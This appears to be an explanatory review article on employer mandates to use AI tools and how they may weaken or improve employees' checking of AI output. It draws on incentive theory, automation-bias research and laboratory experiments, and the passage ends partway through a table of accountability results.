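# Workplace AI mandates and how well employees check AI output

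## What AI mandates require, and how the quality of checking is measured

An AI mandate is a requirement from management that employees use artificial intelligence (AI) tools, or reach an output target by using them. The tools are mostly generative: chatbots that draft text and answer questions, coding assistants that write software, and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Since 2025, employers in software, finance and consulting have issued such requirements, usually reasoning that buying a tool does not get people to use it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual obstacles: workers may prefer their established routines, be reluctant to spend time learning, or fear that showing what AI can do will endanger their jobs.

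AI tools still make mistakes, and employers mostly rely on the person who asked for the output, or a colleague who handles it later, to catch them. Oversight quality is how reliably people notice and correct errors in AI output before it does harm. Verification means checking a piece of output against evidence, tests or one's own judgement before using it. A mandate could plausibly make verification worse by hurrying people or rewarding them for something other than checking. It could also improve verification, since people who use a tool every day may learn where it fails. Very few studies measure both a mandate and the errors people catch under it, so most conclusions about how mandates affect checking come from combining research on mandates with separate research on checking.

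### The forms a mandate takes

The mildest form of AI mandate is a stated expectation. On 7 April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone". Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. His reasons were that people give up after one disappointing prompt and that skill with AI comes only from heavy use. He set no required amount of use, named no formal penalty and gave no instruction about checking what the tools produce.

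Compulsory training is a more definite requirement. Around the end of September 2025, the bank Citi announced mandatory training in writing AI prompts, in a memo sent to 175,000 employees, according to Fortune (2025). HR Dive (2025) reported that about 180,000 employees had to take the course, which lasted ten minutes for experts and thirty for beginners. Citi said it did not require anyone to use AI in day-to-day tasks, so this is a borderline case of an AI mandate.

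A third group of employers makes AI use a criterion in reviews or promotion. In November 2025 Janelle Gale, head of people at Meta, told employees that from 2026 their reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact" (HR Grapevine, 2025). By February the criterion was in force and affected bonuses and promotions, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026), which relies partly on other outlets' reporting. The consultancy Accenture chose a cruder measure. It told senior managers and associate directors that promotion to leadership roles would require "regular adoption" of AI, and in February 2026 it began to collect data on some senior staff's weekly log-ins, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Staff in 12 European countries and in the division that handles US federal contracts were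 exempt.

A manager at Meta has to judge whether AI improved someone's work, and can at least ask whether the work was right. A log-in count records only that a person opened the tool, so two managers who log in every week get the same score even if one checks all of the AI's output and the other checks none of it.

A usage target is a mandate stated as an amount of AI use in a period, such as a number of queries, log-ins or tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes, each about three quarters of a word, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026). Vendors commonly bill by them. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report of November 2026 on workplaces that require "a specific number of tokens" or a certain amount of time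 on AI platforms, but the quoted passage doesn't identify an employer or give a figure. Two other cases are better documented. KPMG said in May 2026 that it had built a dashboard to track whether its US employees met a 75% usage target, according to the BBC's *How 'confused' AI rollout hurts firms and baffles staff*, and the medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied asked for 200 queries a month.

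Leaderboards rank employees by how much AI they use. Unlike a quota, a leaderboard sets no amount that counts as enough, because someone else can always use more.

An output target is a mandate to produce a certain amount of work with AI's help. In 2025, Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told 250 workers he expected them to double or triple their output and try to automate their own jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*. At the language-learning company Duolingo, the chief engineering officer told her team that productivity expectations would rise as AI handled more of the work.

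The strictest mandates are enforced by dismissal. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he gave every engineer until the end of the week to sign up for the company's AI coding assistants and called those who had not to a meeting on Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as a trip, but "some of them didn't, and they got fired" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*).

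Ranking mandates from mild to strict conflates what the employer demands with what happens to people who refuse. Armstrong fired people at Coinbase, but he demanded very little. He told engineers to get set up with the assistants and said they did not have to use them every day yet. At Fiverr, Kaufman asked for two or three times the work and warned that people who failed to adapt would be "doomed", but he attached no formal penalty, as far as has been reported. The Coinbase engineers did not obviously have more reason to skimp on checking than the Fiverr staff. A survey that records only whether an employer "mandates AI" would put both companies in the same category.

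### From pushing use to capping it

In early 2026, people in the technology industry took pride in heavy AI use, which was called "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use.

As costs rose, some companies began to limit AI use and spending. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a firm with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, and Walmart capped the use of an in-house agent, according to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage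 Costs* (2026) reports that Uber's limit was $1,500 per employee per month for each tool and applied only to agentic coding software. AT&T began to limit some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, and Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) names Meta as another firm limiting its spending. By December, Salesforce had set monthly AI budgets of $100 to $1,000 by job role and required a business case for anything larger, according to Kervin's *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (2026).

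Cost was the reason for most of this, but not all. Amazon shut down a leaderboard because it encouraged staff to run pointless tasks. Duolingo made AI use a criterion in performance reviews in 2025, then dropped it after employees complained that the company was promoting AI for its own sake, according to an August 2026 article from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Neither company was responding to a measured decline in how well employees checked AI output.

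The caps did not end the mandates. KPMG announced its target in the same season as the first caps, and the Washington Post was still finding token quotas in November. Starbucks planned to tie a quarter of its technology staff's bonuses to department-wide goals that include AI adoption. Accenture tied promotions to AI use in February, but later asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations because of the expense. An employee can therefore face a minimum and a maximum for AI use at the same time. A spending cap may help checking somewhat if it reduces the amount of AI output, but it may also discourage people from running AI a second time to look for mistakes in the first output.

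### Why usage targets and output targets need separate treatment

A usage target rewards any use of AI, so employees can meet it by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions, without producing anything that anybody relies on. This is called gaming, which means raising a measured number without doing what it was meant to measure. Gaming wastes money and time, but an answer that nobody reads can do little other harm.

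The bigger worry for oversight is that employees will meet the target in earnest by giving the AI tool tasks that it does badly or whose results they cannot judge. The BBC describes a worker named Malcolm whose organisation ended up with a less accurate and much more expensive process, but could say it was embracing AI. Most usage targets also don't count verification, since an hour spent checking figures against the original documents adds no queries or tokens.

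An output target affects checking by increasing the amount of work to review. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check twenty pieces of work, or half an hour for each. If output doubles and the reviewer's hours do not, the reviewer can spend fifteen minutes on each piece, check only half of them, or let a queue build up. A firm can avoid this choice by hiring reviewers or investing in automated tests, so the time pressure on reviewers depends on what management does about reviewing when it raises the target.

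Some goals fall between the two types. Armstrong said that AI wrote about a third of Coinbase's code and that he wanted half by the end of the quarter. Engineers could reach that goal without producing more code in total. Reviewers would then have the same amount to read, but more of it would be code that no colleague had written line by line and could readily explain.

### What counts as good checking

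The easiest thing to measure is review coverage, the share of work items that a human reviews at all. Software companies supply much of the evidence on it because their process for changing shared code leaves a dated record. A programmer edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. Colleagues normally read the altered lines, comment on them, ask for revisions, and approve or reject the change. Automated tests often run as well. Researchers can use these records to count reviews across thousands of changes without watching anyone work. A lawyer who reads through an AI-drafted contract usually leaves no comparable record.

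Coverage does not measure depth, which is how thoroughly the reviewer looked. Researchers approximate depth by the minutes a review took or the comments it produced. A review counts as substantive if it includes a written human comment, not just a silent approval. This approximation is rough, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may approve without commenting, and a comment may be about something as minor as a variable name.

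The detection rate is the share of errors in the output that the checker finds. It comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to know how many errors there were. Experimenters know because they plant the errors themselves. A company cannot do this with its ordinary work, and its records contain only the mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

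A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Another measure is time to correction, which is how long an error stays in the work before someone fixes it. A colleague can correct a wrong price in a draft in a minute, but the same error may cost a good deal of money if it stays on a website for a week.

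The figures below are invented. Each of three teams receives 1,000 pieces of AI output, of which 100 contain an error.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed (coverage) | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (50%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| Errors found (detection rate) | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) | 80 (80%) |
| Sound items wrongly flagged, among those reviewed | 9 of 900 (1%) | 18 of 450 (4%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
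| Errors that get through | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Team A reviews everything and misses four errors in five. Team B picks half the items at random, reads them properly, and finds 40 of the about 50 errors in that half. It lets fewer errors through than Team A despite reviewing half as many items. Team C catches the most errors, but it flags 530 items to find 80 real errors, and a manager with an output target would probably not tolerate that for long.

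The bottom row follows from a simple product:

errors that get through = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

For Team A, that is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80 errors. If an output target doubles the number of items while the error and detection rates stay the same, 160 errors get through. A rise in mistakes reaching customers after a mandate is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that people have become careless. Checking can also get worse while fewer errors get through. If a better model halves the error rate to 5% and Team A's detection rate falls from 20% to 10%, only 45 errors get through in the original 1,000 items.

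### Automation bias and automation complacency

Psychologists studied people's reliance on machines in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed, and two of their terms recur in research on AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working well. A programmer who sees a test fail, reads the AI assistant's confident explanation that the failure is harmless, and merges the change anyway shows automation bias. A programmer who approves the change without opening the file, because the last thirty were fine, shows complacency. The company's records may show both cases as an approval followed by a fault, but they may need different remedies, because only the first programmer saw evidence of a problem.

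"Too little" monitoring implies a standard for how much would be right, which makes complacency hard to define. It isn't worth spending an hour checking for a mistake that occurs once in ten thousand items and takes five minutes to fix. Checking less after a tool improves may be a sensible adjustment. To call it complacency, one needs to know the error rate and the harm a missed error would do, as well as the amount of checking.

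The resulting mistakes come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong output, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an accountant who asks an AI tool to list suspicious payments makes a commission error by blocking a legitimate payment on the list without investigating it, and an omission error by relying on the list and missing a fraudulent payment the tool left out. Omission errors are harder to catch by reading the output because it contains no false statement to notice, so the accountant would have to check the ledger.

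### Telling what a mandate causes

Comparing firms with and without AI mandates is a poor way to measure what mandates do, because the firms also differ in many other ways, such as their industries, their staff and how fast they were already growing. Researchers have two main ways to deal with this problem.

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, for instance to work with or without a usage target. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in detection rates beyond what chance would produce is caused by the target. The result holds for the people, tasks and time span in the experiment, and a one-hour session with volunteers may poorly represent a year of work under a real manager.

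A difference-in-differences comparison estimates an effect without random assignment by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a group that was never affected or not yet affected. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 50% in branches that adopt a mandate, and from 60% to 57% over the same months in branches that do not, the estimated effect is a fall of seven percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the rates in both sets of branches would have moved in parallel without the mandate. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can make it more credible by showing that the rates moved in parallel in earlier months.

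## Theory: how a requirement to use AI could weaken or improve checking

When an employer rewards one part of a job and ignores another, people tend to shift their effort to the rewarded part. Gong and colleagues trace this idea to Steven Kerr, who in 1975 described organisations that reward the action they can measure while hoping for a different result, and to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which modelled the problem mathematically. Their example was a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, which no exam measures. An AI mandate creates a similar problem if the employer counts queries or finished items but not checks.

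### Rewarding use when nobody rewards checking

A small version of the model has a worker who chooses how much effort to put into using AI, *u*, and how much to put into checking, *v*. The employer pays *b* for each unit of use, whether as a bonus or as a penalty avoided. Nobody pays for checking, but each unit of it is worth *k* to the worker, who may take pride in accurate work or fear the blame for a mistake. Effort has a cost:

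cost = u²/2 + v²/2 + guv

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The last term links the two activities. If *g* is positive, using AI more makes checking more costly, for instance because both have to fit into the same afternoon. If *g* is negative, using AI makes checking easier. (The value of *g* has to lie between −1 and 1 for the problem to have a sensible solution.)

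The worker does best by adding effort to each activity until the next unit costs exactly what it brings in:

b = u + gv

k = v + gu

Solving the two equations together gives

v = (k − gb) / (1 − g²)

With *k* fixed at 1, the model gives these results:

| Reward for use, b | Use (g = 0.5) | Checking (g = 0.5) | Use (g = −0.5) | Checking (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
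| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When AI use competes with checking, tripling the reward for use cuts checking by two thirds, even though the worker cares about accuracy as much as before. At the lowest reward, this worker doesn't use AI, so checking there means care taken over work done without it. When using AI makes checking easier, tripling the reward raises checking by 40%.

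The sign of *g* depends on the tool and the task, so theory alone cannot predict whether a mandate will weaken or improve checking. Using a chatbot that produces long reports without references probably takes time away from checking, while a coding assistant that also writes tests may make checking easier. Extra use can also be a form of checking, as when someone asks the AI to review its first answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated employees who supervised an AI agent on software repairs. Those told to keep the agent working used more than twice as many tokens as those told to get a correct result cheaply, and solved about the same share of tasks overall (49% against 48%). On the hardest tasks, however, they solved 40% against 25%, because the supervisors told to work cheaply sometimes stopped before a useful revision. The simulated employees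 were AI models following instructions, so the result shows what persistence achieves but provides little evidence about how people respond to a bonus.

Checking per unit of use falls as the reward rises, whatever the sign of *g*. In the favourable case in the table, it drops from 1.25 to 0.88. After a mandate, a company's staff could therefore spend more total hours on checking while giving each piece of AI output less attention.

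Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one activity, the less employers should reward another that competes with it. If we ignore the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward in the small model is the value of a unit of use to the employer minus *g* times the value of a unit of checking. If a unit of use is worth 1, a unit of checking is worth 3 and *g* is 0.5, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer would gain by discouraging use. This advice depends on people doing some checking without being paid for it, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed teachers would do some unmeasured teaching. If *k* were zero and *g* positive, removing the reward for use would still produce no checking.

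Employers could instead raise *k* by holding employees accountable for mistakes. Xu and colleagues prove that an employee will choose the right amount of checking if the fine for approving a defect, multiplied by the chance that an audit catches it, equals the damage it causes. If a defect costs $1,000 and audits catch one in ten, the fine has to be $10,000. Few employers could collect that much, and the proof also assumes that the employee is risk-neutral.

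Rewarding use also makes usage figures less informative, an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed of British monetary policy that a stable pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control (quoted in *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Marilyn Strathern. Before a company sets a usage target, its heaviest users may well be the people who have worked out what the tool is good for, so a manager can reasonably take a high count as a sign of skill. Once the count affects bonuses, people can also raise it by submitting the same question repeatedly.

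Gaming is only one way the link between queries and skill can weaken. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection and causal intervention as well as adversarial behaviour. An honest employee who doubles their queries because they are required to also weakens the link, because skill had been producing the queries and extra queries don't necessarily produce skill. This makes the company's statistics less reliable, but it need not make checking worse.

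### A reviewer with ten hours a week

An output target can weaken checking even if nobody's motives change. Take again the reviewer with ten hours a week for 20 items, or 30 minutes each. In this invented illustration, 5% of the items contain an error, which makes one a week on average. The chance of finding an error in *t* minutes is

detection rate = 1 − exp(−t/20)

This curve rises quickly at first and then flattens, since reviewers find the obvious mistakes early. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this form as common in models of checking. After 30 minutes the reviewer has a 78% chance of finding an error, so 0.22 errors a week get through. If output doubles to 40 items and the hours stay the same, each item gets 15 minutes and detection falls to 53%. There are then two errors a week instead of one, and 0.94 get through, about 4.2 times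 as many as before. To get back to 0.22, the company would need either an AI error rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%, or about 29 hours of reviewing a week, nearly three times as many as before.

The result depends heavily on how hard the errors are to find, which the 20 in the formula sets:

| Minutes needed to find 63% of errors | Missed per week, 20 items | Missed per week, 40 items | Increase |
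|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 40-fold |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 4.2-fold |
| 60 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 2.6-fold |

Misses increase by the largest ratio for easy errors, but these do the least harm, with about one miss every ten weeks. The reviewer already missed most of the very hard errors, so doubling the output little more than doubles the misses. Real reviewers may be close to the bottom row. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with AI help, and inferred that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate is for one person and uses a strict standard, which required matching experts on all 14 possible findings.

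The illustration also assumes that the reviewer divides the time equally among the items. Giving a random half of the 40 items the full 30 minutes and accepting the rest unchecked would be worse, with 1.22 missed errors a week. But a reviewer who can guess where the errors are may do better by checking only half the items, provided that half contains more than about 68% of the errors.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Naito has not calibrated this theory, but cites evidence from patent offices. When promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners are presumably no less able than before, so lack of time is a natural explanation.

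Naito mainly discusses patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders can keep sending in more work, whereas an employer controls its own output target. Time pressure can also change how people do the original work. In Huang and colleagues' model, a tight time budget led some workers who would otherwise have done a task themselves to hand it to AI without checking the result.

### People who comply without conviction

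Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people tend to put more thought and persistence into an activity when they feel they have chosen it than when they feel controlled. This suggests that employees who are reluctant to follow an AI mandate will do the minimum, opening the tool and accepting whatever it produces. At the medical-device company with a query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task, which is consistent with employees opening the tool just to meet the requirement.

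Research on how people take up new software gives the argument mixed support. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which orders from the top did not guarantee adoption, while managers who provided training and resources increased developers' trust in the tools. It also cites a study in which an organisation's stance had little effect either way. The paper's own research compared 27 pairs of developers at a large software company that heavily promoted AI. Each pair came from the same team, but one member used the coding assistant far more often. The frequent users tended to treat it as a collaborator and keep trying when it failed, while the infrequent users more often saw it as a feature and quickly gave up.

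If those attitudes come before heavy use, requiring heavy use may not produce them. But the attitudes may instead grow with practice, and interviews cannot show which came first. Miller and colleagues did not measure how well anyone checked the output, and promoting a tool is weaker than requiring it.

It is also doubtful that reluctance makes people check carelessly. Someone who resents an AI tool may distrust everything it produces and check it more closely than an enthusiast would. Or they may submit the required queries, ignore the answers and do the work as they always have. Reluctance should harm oversight mainly when people put the AI's output into their work and no longer feel responsible for its mistakes. In the incentive model, this loss of responsibility would be a fall in *k*.

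Some people also have a good reason to avoid AI. In the model by Huang and colleagues, each worker does the task alone, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. The workers who keep doing the task themselves are quick at it and relatively poor at checking AI. In the standard example, a worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker cannot usefully check the AI's output, an order to delegate would lower accuracy from 75% to 65%, even without any resentment or laziness. Huang and colleagues did not model mandates, but a mandate mainly affects people who would otherwise not delegate, and their model suggests that pushing these people to delegate may make results worse.

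### How required use could make trust more accurate

The incentive model leaves out a serious argument for mandates, which is that people cannot judge a tool they hardly use, and what they do see of it may mislead them. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, sales staff at an online education company often used a new matching algorithm only on their poor leads. Suppose the algorithm raises the success rate from 5% to 6% on poor leads and from 20% to 24% on good ones (these numbers are also invented). A saleswoman who handles the good leads herself and uses the algorithm for the poor ones will see 20% success without it and 6% with it. She will conclude that it is useless, keep it away from the good leads, and never find out otherwise. In the company's experiment, three weeks of compulsory use corrected such beliefs and raised later use.

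The same reasoning applies to errors. A lawyer who uses AI only to tidy up emails will not discover that it sometimes invents court cases, but a colleague who has to use it for research, and looks up the cases, will soon find out and know what to check next time. Experience could also help the overworked reviewer with 40 items, who benefits from skipping some only if they know which are risky. A mandate may therefore reduce the total amount of checking and still improve the detection rate.

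But people learn about AI's errors by using it only if they find out what it got wrong. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision maker, such as a doctor considering biopsies, who learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor overrules it, no result comes back. In some conditions the doctor never decides whether the machine is better, and sometimes the doctor wrongly concludes that it is. Requiring the doctor to consult the machine would not supply the missing results. Employees in many jobs have the same difficulty. A consultant may never learn that an estimate of market size was wrong by half, although an accountant may hear within days that a payment bounced.

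Learning also takes time, and some mandates take that time away. Miller and colleagues describe a "Productivity Pressure Paradox", in which managers expect more output without supporting learning, so developers lack the time to learn the skills that would save them time. A usage target that comes with free hours for practice might therefore help employees learn, whereas an output target that takes effect immediately might hinder them.

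Finally, people who learn that a tool is better than they thought will probably check it less. That is an improvement if they were doing needless checks, but they can end up checking too little. Huang and colleagues found that workers who believed the AI was right 70% of the time, when it was right 65% of the time, handed over too much work, and the quality of work fell for more of them. Underestimating the AI reduced both the gains and the losses.

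### Whether better AI needs less checking

Even if mandates reduce checking, that may not matter much if AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a half-hour check costs $30 in wages and catches 78% of errors, and each missed error costs $1,000. The check saves $39 on average when 5% of items contain an error, which justifies its cost, but only $7.80 when 1% do, in which case the employer should want staff to check less.

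Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that a person working with a better AI has less reason to investigate, because the effort is worthwhile less often. Suppose the AI's preferred option is worth 80% as much to the person as the one they would have chosen themselves. If the AI finds its preferred option half the time, the reward for investigating is 60% of what it would be without AI. If the AI finds it nine times in ten, the reward is 28%. They conclude that an employer with a perfect AI should let it decide, but that an employer with an imperfect one may do better by choosing a less reliable system, because people then stay alert. Dell'Acqua builds a similar model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

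The pay needed for consistent oversight also rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In the half-hour check example, if the employer pays a bonus for each item that turns out correct, a reviewer who never looks will collect it 95% of the time when the error rate is 5%. To make checking worth $30 of effort, the bonus has to be about $770 per item. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has to be about $7,700. The employer would pay that bonus on almost every item, though it might be able to recover the money by lowering basic pay.

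The usual objection to the case for less checking is that people are bad at noticing rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 16% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn. This is a real problem, but the same figures partly support the case for less checking. Misses fell from 1.6% of all trials to 0.3% because there were fewer targets to miss. A visual search task cannot establish that checking AI output works the same way, but if it does, the number of items would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit.

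Naito objects that where mistakes do severe harm, the absolute number of failures matters, and that number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The remaining errors may also be worse than the ones that disappeared, since developers will tend to fix the obvious ones first.

Better AI can even lower quality if people who work more accurately without it start to rely on it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, suppose the AI improves from 65% to 70% correct. A quick worker who gets 75% right alone but checks badly may now find that the effort saved is worth the extra mistakes. If the worker switches to using AI output unchecked, the share of correct work falls from 75% to 70%.

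### What each argument predicts

If a shortage of reviewing time is the main problem, missed errors should jump as soon as output rises and fall again when the company adds reviewers. In that case, a usage target that people meet with trivial queries should have little effect. Under the incentive model, checking should fall even when the workload stays the same, and fall further the more pay depends on use, except where the tool makes checking easier. Comparing two companies with the same target but different bonuses would be a good test.

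If the motivational argument is right, unwilling users should accept more wrong answers than willing users who use AI equally often. If they catch more errors instead, resentment is making them suspicious and the argument fails. If the learning argument is right, checking should take weeks or months to improve, and should improve most among people who previously avoided the tool and in jobs where mistakes are soon discovered. The improvement should also outlast the mandate, whereas the effect of a bonus should fade when the bonus stops.

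If people check less because AI has improved, checking should fall after each new model, with or without a mandate. Many employers have introduced mandates and better models within the same few months, so simply comparing checking before and after a mandate would mix the two effects.

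## Laboratory experiments on missed AI errors, pressure and accountability

Experimenters can test several of these predictions directly. They have varied factors such as how reliable the machine is, how much people are paid for accuracy, whether they have to justify their decisions and how much time they have. Hardly any have pressured people to use AI, so their results are better evidence about what makes people check than about what a mandate does.

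### Watching machines in a flight simulator

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic test of whether people stop watching a machine that performs consistently. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well, however reliable the system was.

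Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and upheld the main finding. They concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. The reassuring result for people with only one task has held up less well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research that found automation bias even in people with a single task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify. Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove the person was monitoring too little, because someone who divides their attention sensibly among several instruments will still miss some failures.

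*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar simulated flight to test whether people rely less on an imperfect automated aid if they have to justify themselves afterwards. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. A usage target instead makes employees accountable for how much they use AI. If accountability works by directing attention to whatever people will have to explain, there is little reason to expect a usage target to improve checking.

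Both experiments tested students or other volunteers in a simulator, where a fault shows up on a gauge and disappears if nobody reacts. Someone checking an AI-written report can reread the finished text, so newer experiments with documents and images are closer to the work that mandates affect.

### Paying people to be right

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person reviewed ten tables and said whether the figure suggested for each was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

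The researchers randomly varied three things. The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Half of all participants could also win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they were among the most accurate tenth.

People who began with three wrong suggestions did about as well on the later tables as people who began with three right ones. Perhaps those who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The bonus made no measurable difference either. However, a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, so this is a weak test of whether money improves checking.

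Having to supply the right figure when rejecting a suggestion made people reject fewer suggestions, both correct and wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who could reject a suggestion without correcting it. The difference in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. They still present the extra effort as harmful in their abstract, which is fair if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it often does at work. Many AI tools let people accept a draft with one click but leave them to rewrite it if they object, and that extra effort may also make someone with an output target object less.

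Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. This is evidence against the idea that reluctant users check carelessly. However, Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, and nobody forced the sceptics to use AI. Sceptics who accept a paid task on a website may behave differently from those who have to fill a quota for an employer.

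People's understanding of the task mattered more than any of the three conditions. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the accounting rules, and only 21% accepted it. A larger bonus would probably not have helped much with errors that people could not recognise.

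In the first experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was wrong about roughly half the reviews. Some participants received fixed pay, while others started with a bonus and lost part of it with each mistake. On high-stakes reviews, each mistake cost $0.80 of a $2 bonus, so three mistakes used it up. On low-stakes reviews, each mistake cost $0.10 of a $1 bonus.

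On high-stakes reviews, people in the bonus group who had first judged wrongly were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's correct verdict. The bonus group was no better at resisting wrong verdicts. On low-stakes reviews, it resisted them less well than the fixed-pay group, perhaps because everyone in the bonus group judged both kinds of review and saved their effort for the ones that paid. The incentive model in the theory section predicts a similar shift.

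Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. But accuracy was close to chance, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% with a bonus. Only 85 people remained in the analysis, and they apparently could not tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so more effort was unlikely to improve their accuracy. The most relevant measure for oversight is resistance to wrong advice, which was no higher with high stakes than with fixed pay.

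### Making people answer for their checking

*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports six experiments on whether complacency comes from a lack of accountability. Of the 1,370 participants, 160 worked in retail. Each participant imagined doing an office job, read the relevant facts, and then reviewed something an AI had drafted. In the first experiment, they reviewed four social-media posts for a clothing shop, two of which contained errors. One wrongly said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the other promised free shipping on all orders, when the offer applied only to orders over $50.

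Le and Kunz created high accountability by telling participants that they were responsible for checking the AI's work thoroughly, that a manager would review it, and that they would have to justify their decisions. They told the low-accountability group that it was responsible only for basic checks and that the work could go to the client without a manager's review. The instructions therefore also differed in how much checking they asked for, so participants in the low-accountability group who skimmed the posts were partly following instructions.

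Participants then rated how accountable they felt and how complacent they were about the AI's work. In all six experiments, those who felt less accountable were more complacent:

| Experiment | Felt accountability, high version | Felt accountability, low version | Extra complacency per one-point fall in felt accountability | Implied difference in complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: social-media posts | 6.07 | 5.63 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
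| 1B: feedback report (retail staff) | 6.03 | 4.87 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2: promotional email | 6.32 | 3.56 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
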